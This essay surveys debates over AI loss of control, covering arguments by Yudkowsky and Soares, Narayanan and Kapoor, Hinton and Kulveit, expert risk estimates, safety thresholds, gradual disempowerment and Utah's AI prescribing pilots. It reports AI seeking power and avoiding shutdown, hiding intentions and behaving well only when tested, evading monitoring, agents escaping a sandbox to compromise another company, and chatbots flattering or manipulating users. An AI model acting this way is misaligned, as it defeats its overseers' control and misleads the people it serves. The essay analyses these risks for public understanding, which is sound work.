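Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the later steps are close to certain once anyone builds superintelligence. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts with the fact that developers don't write goals into modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the examples it sees, and the system acquires whatever goals produce that behaviour.

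Those goals may have unexpected results in new circumstances. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which had been a good guide to nourishing food. Humans then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy that taste without providing nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally odd preferences, which it could best satisfy in a world where people had no particular role.

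An AI wouldn't have to hate people to take control from them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable planner has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They compare the contest to a chess game against the best computer program, where a spectator can't predict the program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They also think people would get no second attempt, because a superintelligence that escaped control would prevent one. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

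Some people inside the companies hold part of this view. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more reliable before they build it.

The comparison with evolution has an obvious weakness, because developers can test a system, examine its workings and retrain it, and natural selection could do none of this. Carlsmith makes the related point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers understand far too little of what they see, and that good behaviour in a weak system is no guide to how a strong one will behave. They may be right, but this makes their argument difficult to test in advance, because both sides would expect a weak system to behave well.

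Their argument is also about superintelligence, not machines that match people. Matching human ability makes it urgent only if AI that can do a researcher's job soon produces something far more capable.

### Whether people can withhold power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think Yudkowsky and others worry too much about intelligence and too little about power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system acts through accounts, machines and permissions, and people can decide which of these to give it.

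Many of the proposed remedies come from ordinary engineering and security. A bank doesn't let a clerk approve her own loan, and some stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices plunge. For AI, developers could give each system only the access its job requires, keep records of what it does, and build a separate mechanism to cut it off. The advantage is that nobody has to solve alignment first, because a system with terrible goals can do little harm without access.

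Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the old story about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into paperclips. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs before anyone let it run a factory, and that one that took instructions so literally would fail at them. Businesses also have a reason to keep AI under control, since a delivery robot that ignores its owner loses money.

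This account explains well why an AI system wouldn't gain control merely by being clever, but it is less convincing about a system that hides its intentions. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk of being caught, and such a system would do all the smaller jobs well. Withholding power also requires many people to do so at once. If a company gives its AI unrestricted access to the company's accounts and profits from doing so, its rivals will be tempted to follow.

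Yudkowsky and Soares would argue that a superintelligence could take access that nobody had given it. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor partly because the two sides have different machines in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences to improve along with AI, and they distrust arguments about a superintelligence so capable that no defence could stop it.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge by being stronger than AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A baby can't outwit or overpower its mother, but she gets up at night to feed it because she cares what happens to it.

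Most plans for controlling AI depend on people still being able to enforce them, but an AI that cared about people would have a reason to protect them even if they could no longer control it. Hinton expected such an AI to keep its instinct to care, just as few mothers would take a pill to stop loving their children. He admitted he didn't know how to build one.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, said Hinton's idea resembled his own proposal to build systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. But obedience and care can conflict, because a good mother sometimes has to refuse what her toddler demands.

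The comparison fails, as Li objects, because a baby influences its mother without controlling her. She decides where it lives and when it goes to bed. People in the baby's position might be safe and well cared for, but they would not be in charge. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as warning, similarly, that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

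As a technical plan, Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts is the alignment problem with care for people as the goal. It requires a machine only to act reliably for people's good, not to feel tenderness, but nobody knows how to guarantee either. Even in humans, maternal instincts don't guarantee good care, since a few mothers harm their children.

### Whether social skill adds to the danger

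An AI that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs of loss of control, including deception and the manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people who operate a system. Carlsmith lists persuasion, payment, promises and threats among the ways a power-seeking system could obtain human labour. A system that can't act physically might still persuade someone to act for it.

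In experiments, AI-generated content can persuade people as effectively as human-written content, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. AI could therefore campaign cheaply and without a break, but human campaigners fail most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Most experiments are a poor test of this prediction because participants lose nothing by changing their minds.

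AI companions could gain influence in a different way, because after months of conversation a user may trust a companion more than they would trust an advertisement. Users may also resist losing a companion. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular chatbot model, in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. This showed that people's affection for a system can make it harder to switch off, though no AI had planned the objections.

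Social skill makes an AI system more dangerous mainly by weakening safeguards that depend on people. It does not give the system harmful goals. A bank can reduce the risk of fraud by requiring two people to approve a large payment, since a con artist then has to fool both. An AI company can do the same with its most sensitive decisions.

### What experts' probabilities are worth

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 250. Some of the lowest come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various risks who took part made predictions and spent months trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The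 debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group of respondents gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a disaster can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes combined. The wording of the second question probably made loss of control seem more likely by bringing it to mind.

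Most of the higher figures come from individuals, such as Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's warning. Axios reports figures for him, Elon Musk, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
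| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Musk | AI catastrophe | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yampolskiy | AI catastrophe | 99.99% |

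Some of these people were estimating the chance that everyone dies, while others included the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive without power. LeCun gives no figure, but he told an interviewer that catastrophe was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton has put a number on the risk of human extinction, but he says people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling". Forecasters can check a 30% chance of rain against hundreds of days on which they made the same forecast. They can't check an estimate of extinction this way, because it has never happened and no one would survive it to improve the method.

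In the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the shorter-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

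Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of disaster can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds. Both reactions make sense, because the figure is too unreliable for a family to plan the next decade around, but high enough that an engineer who could not rule it out would not let the plane take off.

### Current systems and the incidents of 2026

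Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". To reach those levels, a system would need several difficult abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. They also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and warned that managing it might take a lot of preparation.

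Six months later, OpenAI's agents left the environment they were meant to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models as a result. OpenAI has since said that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

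OpenAI could still halt the work, so this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But several elements of it were present: the agents could break into another company's systems, they gained access that nobody had meant to give them, and the barrier around them failed.

The agents' goals are harder to judge from their actions. An agent might break out because it has a hidden aim, or because breaking out is the quickest way to finish its assigned task. The second is closer to recklessness than rebellion, but it is still dangerous because an agent can compromise a company's systems without meaning harm. Faulty training may be partly to blame. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

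The Hugging Face incident partly counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the agents obtained access that people had withheld, although people then stopped them. It doesn't prove Yudkowsky and Soares right, because agents that people can stop are weak evidence about a superintelligence that they couldn't.

Carlsmith expected AI failures to become more severe but thought people would contain them, and that the failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He also worried that such warnings would not be enough. Climate change, for example, has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on the problem in the 1980s.

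OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". His colleague Dean Ball described a possible next stage, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power. Such agents would be harder to stop because nobody could shut them down by cancelling an account.

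The February judgement has not been overturned, but it is ten months old and AI has improved quickly since. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August, says researchers should continuously monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos for the risk that these systems could power agents that can carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

### How safety frameworks use thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to match safeguards to a model's abilities before something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, explains that a company first names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to create and use biological or chemical weapons. The company then tests its models for those capabilities and uses the results to decide whether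 it can keep developing or release them.

A test might give beginners a harmless simulation of part of a dangerous task, let only some of them use the model, and measure how much more often those people succeed. The result depends on how much the model helps people, not on whether it matches human ability, so a model could cross the threshold while remaining worse than an expert.

Some frameworks also cover control directly. Google DeepMind has committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control", according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The report notes that "loss of control" still has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to set a threshold for it.

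Tests of ability also may not show how a system will behave outside the test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists, as one condition for a takeover, that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well whenever it was being tested, so evaluators would need evidence about what it does when it believes nobody is watching.

The companies also largely police themselves. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the frameworks as voluntary and says that few jurisdictions have formal requirements. California is an exception. Its Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, though reporting happens after the incident.

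### The dispute over a limit on intelligence

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes it as an industry-wide measure. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were picking at random from ten words, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use "loss", which is the same measure on a logarithmic scale.

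In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that companies must follow the same rules, because otherwise a cautious company will fall behind.

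Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. OpenAI can compare its models on it as far back as GPT-3.5, and researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

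According to his figures, reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could change its training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

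The two companies are closer than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan welcomed this and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. Kaplan's additions seem worth having because the ability to evade monitoring bears directly on control, whereas predicting text well does not. But they would be harder to measure, and a model that was good at evading monitoring might hide that from its testers.

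In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what exists so far. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A limit that each company can interpret for itself would restrain careful companies most, which is the problem Altman and Brockman say they want to solve.

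Anthropic has meanwhile announced smaller restrictions on itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Two weeks is a short time to discover concealed behavior in a model, but if Anthropic disclosed when the model was finished, outsiders could at least check whether the company had waited.

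## Handing over control by choice

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in charge by deciding what power to give AI. That works only if people keep refusing to give AI power when giving it would be cheaper or easier. People could instead literally "let" the robots take over, by handing over control through many decisions that each seem sensible, without any AI system seeking power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could end that need.

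### Why it matters to be needed

People steer society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have through working and spending matters more. A woman can buy coffee on her way to work because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. As long as people do most of the earning and spending, companies have to make things people want, whether or not anyone at the company cares about those people.

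Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers to obey orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

Beliefs and customs have also depended on people to pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become.

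AI could weaken all of these ties. If machines do most of the work, people lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their spending power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less by neglecting its citizens, and automated police have no relatives among the public who might make them reluctant to use force.

Ideas could also spread with less human help. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of culture that lasts partly because machines reproduce it easily.

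Competition puts pressure on companies and countries to hand control to AI. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that use AI instead.

People may struggle to use whichever part of society they still control to repair the others, because power in one area brings power elsewhere. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them.

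In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say, much as some Indigenous cultures in North America flourish artistically but have little influence over the states around them. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

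### Where human parity comes in

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI matched humans at all cognitive work, moving would no longer help, because AI could also do the next job, provided it was cheap enough.

But people could start losing influence well before AI matches them at every task. Kulveit and colleagues call one cause "anticipatory disinvestment". A 16-year-old who expects AI to do all translation by the time she graduates may drop French, and if enough pupils do the same, her school may stop teaching it. A few years later there are fewer translators, so companies need AI even if it is worse than they had hoped. Dropping French may be sensible for her, but when thousands of families make the same choice, it adds to a general loss of influence.

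People also choose AI that is worse than a person. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get unlimited patience and affection from others, so many will accept a poorer version from an AI that is always available.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. The model assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do falls to zero within a fixed time, so it illustrates a possibility rather than making a prediction. If it is roughly right, a family could earn more each year and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the warnings were mistaken.

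*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. One solicitor with an AI assistant might take the work of three solicitors without one, and every client would still have a human solicitor.

All this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. If progress stalled before AI matched humans, people would keep the jobs that machines couldn't do, and those jobs would give them some bargaining power. Anticipatory disinvestment could still do damage, because it depends on what people expect.

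### Owning the machines and voting on the rules

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the argument, is that somebody would still own the machines even if nobody earned a wage. Income from AI would go to its human owners by default, and they could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. People with money would also still decide which films, songs and ideas sold.

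This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to a family without shares. The critic accepts that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and thinks the more likely danger is that a few owners, executives and officials would gain extreme power. A mother whose government ignores her may not care much whether machines or billionaires influence it instead.

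Owners also need a government that protects their property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends can't replace lost assets if nobody will pay for her work. Early wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

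Taxing AI requires voters who can make a government act. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI with "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, concludes from this comparison that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to. It overstates the comparison by wrongly describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its history suggests that rules set early can last, and that a government can keep serving people whose taxes it needs less.

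Kulveit and colleagues favour taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect both to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries without such rules might also grow faster, so the strongest economies would be those where people have the least say.

### Preferring a person

People may also keep choosing human services after machines can match them. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, most participants chose to hear from a person even though AI replies got higher ratings. If parents keep paying for human childminders, teachers and swimming coaches, those people will keep earning.

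The preference for human service has limits. In Perry's experiment, most people took an immediate chatbot reply instead of waiting for a human one. Customers also need money to pay for human services, and if most wages have disappeared, that money has to come from owning machines or from the state.

Work that people merely prefer a human to do also gives workers less power than work only humans can do. A strike by train drivers can stop a city today. If machines ran the trains and the power stations, a strike by swimming coaches would only cancel some lessons. So a preference for human company could protect jobs and children's relationships without protecting people's influence over governments. That protection would still matter a lot to a parent whose main fear is that a chatbot will replace her child's friends.

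### Whether an honest AI would help

An aligned AI could warn people where their decisions were leading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose control by accident if they had truthful, superhumanly capable AI advisers. They would know what was coming and have every reason to prevent it. If the problem were gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond. Handing decisions to an aligned AI might also lead to better decisions.

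Kulveit is more critical of such hopes. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he treats leaving the problem to future AI as one way people avoid thinking about it.

The critic also imagines how an honest adviser could fail. Suppose about 20 leading companies compete for customers. Many customers don't want to hear that humanity is wasting its future, so they buy AI that plays down the danger. Others pay for truthful AI but offend their neighbours when they pass on its warnings. This scenario seems believable because chatbots already flatter users who enjoy agreement. Solving alignment in the narrow sense might therefore not be enough, since an AI that did just what its user wanted could keep quiet about something the user needed to know.

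People might not feel they had lost anything. A woman who loses her job or her vote knows it, but she may not notice if AI gradually changes her tastes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is therefore hard to detect, so boycotts and elections can't be relied on to stop it. A boy who has always had a chatbot for company may not miss a kind of friendship he has never had.

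However, people also feel content after changes that really were improvements, so contentment is no evidence either way. Researchers would need to measure something else, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how common and deep relationships with AI become.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote another researcher, Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch thought people would most probably cede control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch didn't assume that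 alignment would be solved, which explains some of the difference, but both numbers are personal judgements.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is deliberately handing a small set of medical decisions to AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatment to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles and gets a treatment plan within about 15 minutes, for $4.99 a month (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and must refuse or refer severe cases and pregnant patients.

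Supervision loosens in stages, which the state sets out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every reported side effect |

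ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Under either timetable, most patients in the last stage will get a prescription that no physician has looked at.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious harm to patients, and written approval from the state. Those conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare problems. Even if the treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in the first 100. This matters less for acne cream than for heart medicine, so it makes sense to start with acne.

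Sampling can also miss errors that nobody reports. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were poor choices that caused no obvious side effects. A 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months.

On paper, the state can easily take the decision back. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The company must report a serious event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

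In Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that physicians were still approving every refill and that the board's role was advisory.

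The officials could have stopped the pilot and chose not to, so this was not loss of control. Their reason was fair while physicians checked everything. But the doctors who were most worried could not stop it themselves. The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and made it harder for the AI to move to lighter supervision. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office. So objections can still lead to changes, at least in a program of this size.

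Returning control to doctors will be harder if the pilots grow. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the state has too few health workers and long waits. A return to full human review would require the physicians Utah is short of. A few doctors can step in for 100 acne patients, but if the system treated half a million patients with many drugs, officials might hesitate to pause it when it was faulty because the alternative would be no treatment at all. The state had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, and Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13.

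A surprise drill would show whether the state can still reverse the handover. Officials could order physicians to approve every prescription for a week and record how long patients waited. They could also ask who can pause the pilot, and whether that includes anyone who doesn't benefit from its success.

### When checking becomes a formality

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer checks the machine's answers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept those answers unchecked, can make a supervised system look safer than it is.

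Utah relies heavily on how often physicians agree with the AI. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in earlier cases. In the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the State of Utah. High agreement is impressive if clinicians reach their own conclusions first. In both pilots, though, physicians approve a decision the AI has already proposed, so a tired doctor who clicks "approve" raises the agreement rate as much as a careful one who finds nothing wrong.

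A second independent reviewer may notice what the first missed, but helps less if both are inclined to trust the same AI suggestion. Better AI can make this problem worse, since a doctor who has checked 300 correct prescriptions in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The worry is reasonable, but continuous review by people who have stopped paying attention would be little better. The state could check whether physicians are paying attention by slipping some wrong recommendations in among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It could also have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation. These checks would add a test of the physicians to the outside audits Utah already plans for the AI's safeguards.

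Deferring to a machine isn't always a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as disempowering only when it has certain bad effects, such as giving someone a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. A doctor who accepts a correct warning that two drugs interact has lost nothing. Automation bias causes harm when the machine is wrong and the doctor would otherwise have noticed the error.

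People can lose the skill to notice problems even if they stay attentive. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours without AI's help. Those clinicians might have checked as carefully as ever and still missed more. A hospital that wants to be able to switch its AI off has to keep its staff both attentive and in practice.

### Parents who follow AI over their instincts

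Families make similar handovers with much less supervision. In April 2026, Lurie Children's, an American children's hospital, surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 17 or under for *AI and Parenting*. It found that 81% had used AI for parenting tasks and 31% had followed its advice over their own instincts. Of that 31%, 30% had done so on health (about 9% of all the parents) and 26% on emotional guidance (about 8%).

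The survey doesn't show whether the parents or the AI were right. A father who wants antibiotics for a cold does well to accept a chatbot's explanation that they won't help. But a mother who feels that her baby is seriously ill may be making a terrible mistake if she stays at home because a chatbot's answer was reassuring. The 31% would include both of them, as well as a parent who went against their instinct only once, over something as minor as a packed lunch.

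Half of the parents said they always double-check AI's parenting advice, 41% said they sometimes do, and 9% said they never do. Parents may remember being more careful than they were. How they check also matters, because a second chatbot may only repeat a mistake that a pediatrician could catch.

Parents' trust in AI doesn't closely follow their use of it. Health was the most common subject, at 53%, although 38% of parents were hesitant to rely on AI for it. Perhaps they use it to decide what to ask a doctor, or because no other help is available in the middle of the night.

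*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to think about what a parent might lose. It defines disempowerment, in simplified form, as:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve as they now rely on the adviser

Both amounts are based on the person's original goals, so the adviser can't improve the result by changing what the person wants. Good advice lowers the figure. But the model also includes how much the person could still secure while ignoring the adviser, and under its assumptions, that amount shrinks as the adviser's influence grows.

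A father might spend three years asking a chatbot about each of his daughter's fevers. She gets good care, but if he has never learned which signs are dangerous, he will be in trouble on the night the chatbot is unavailable or wrong. If he had used it to learn those signs, he could have had the same good advice and needed it less each year.

To find out which of these has happened, he could write down what he would do before he asks the chatbot, then compare that with its answer. If he can explain why he changed his mind, he is still making the decision. It is a bad sign if he can't say what he would have done, or if he would follow the chatbot even when his daughter looked much sicker than its answer implied. He also needs someone else to call, such as a nurse or his own mother, and he is less likely to have someone if he stopped calling them when he got the chatbot.
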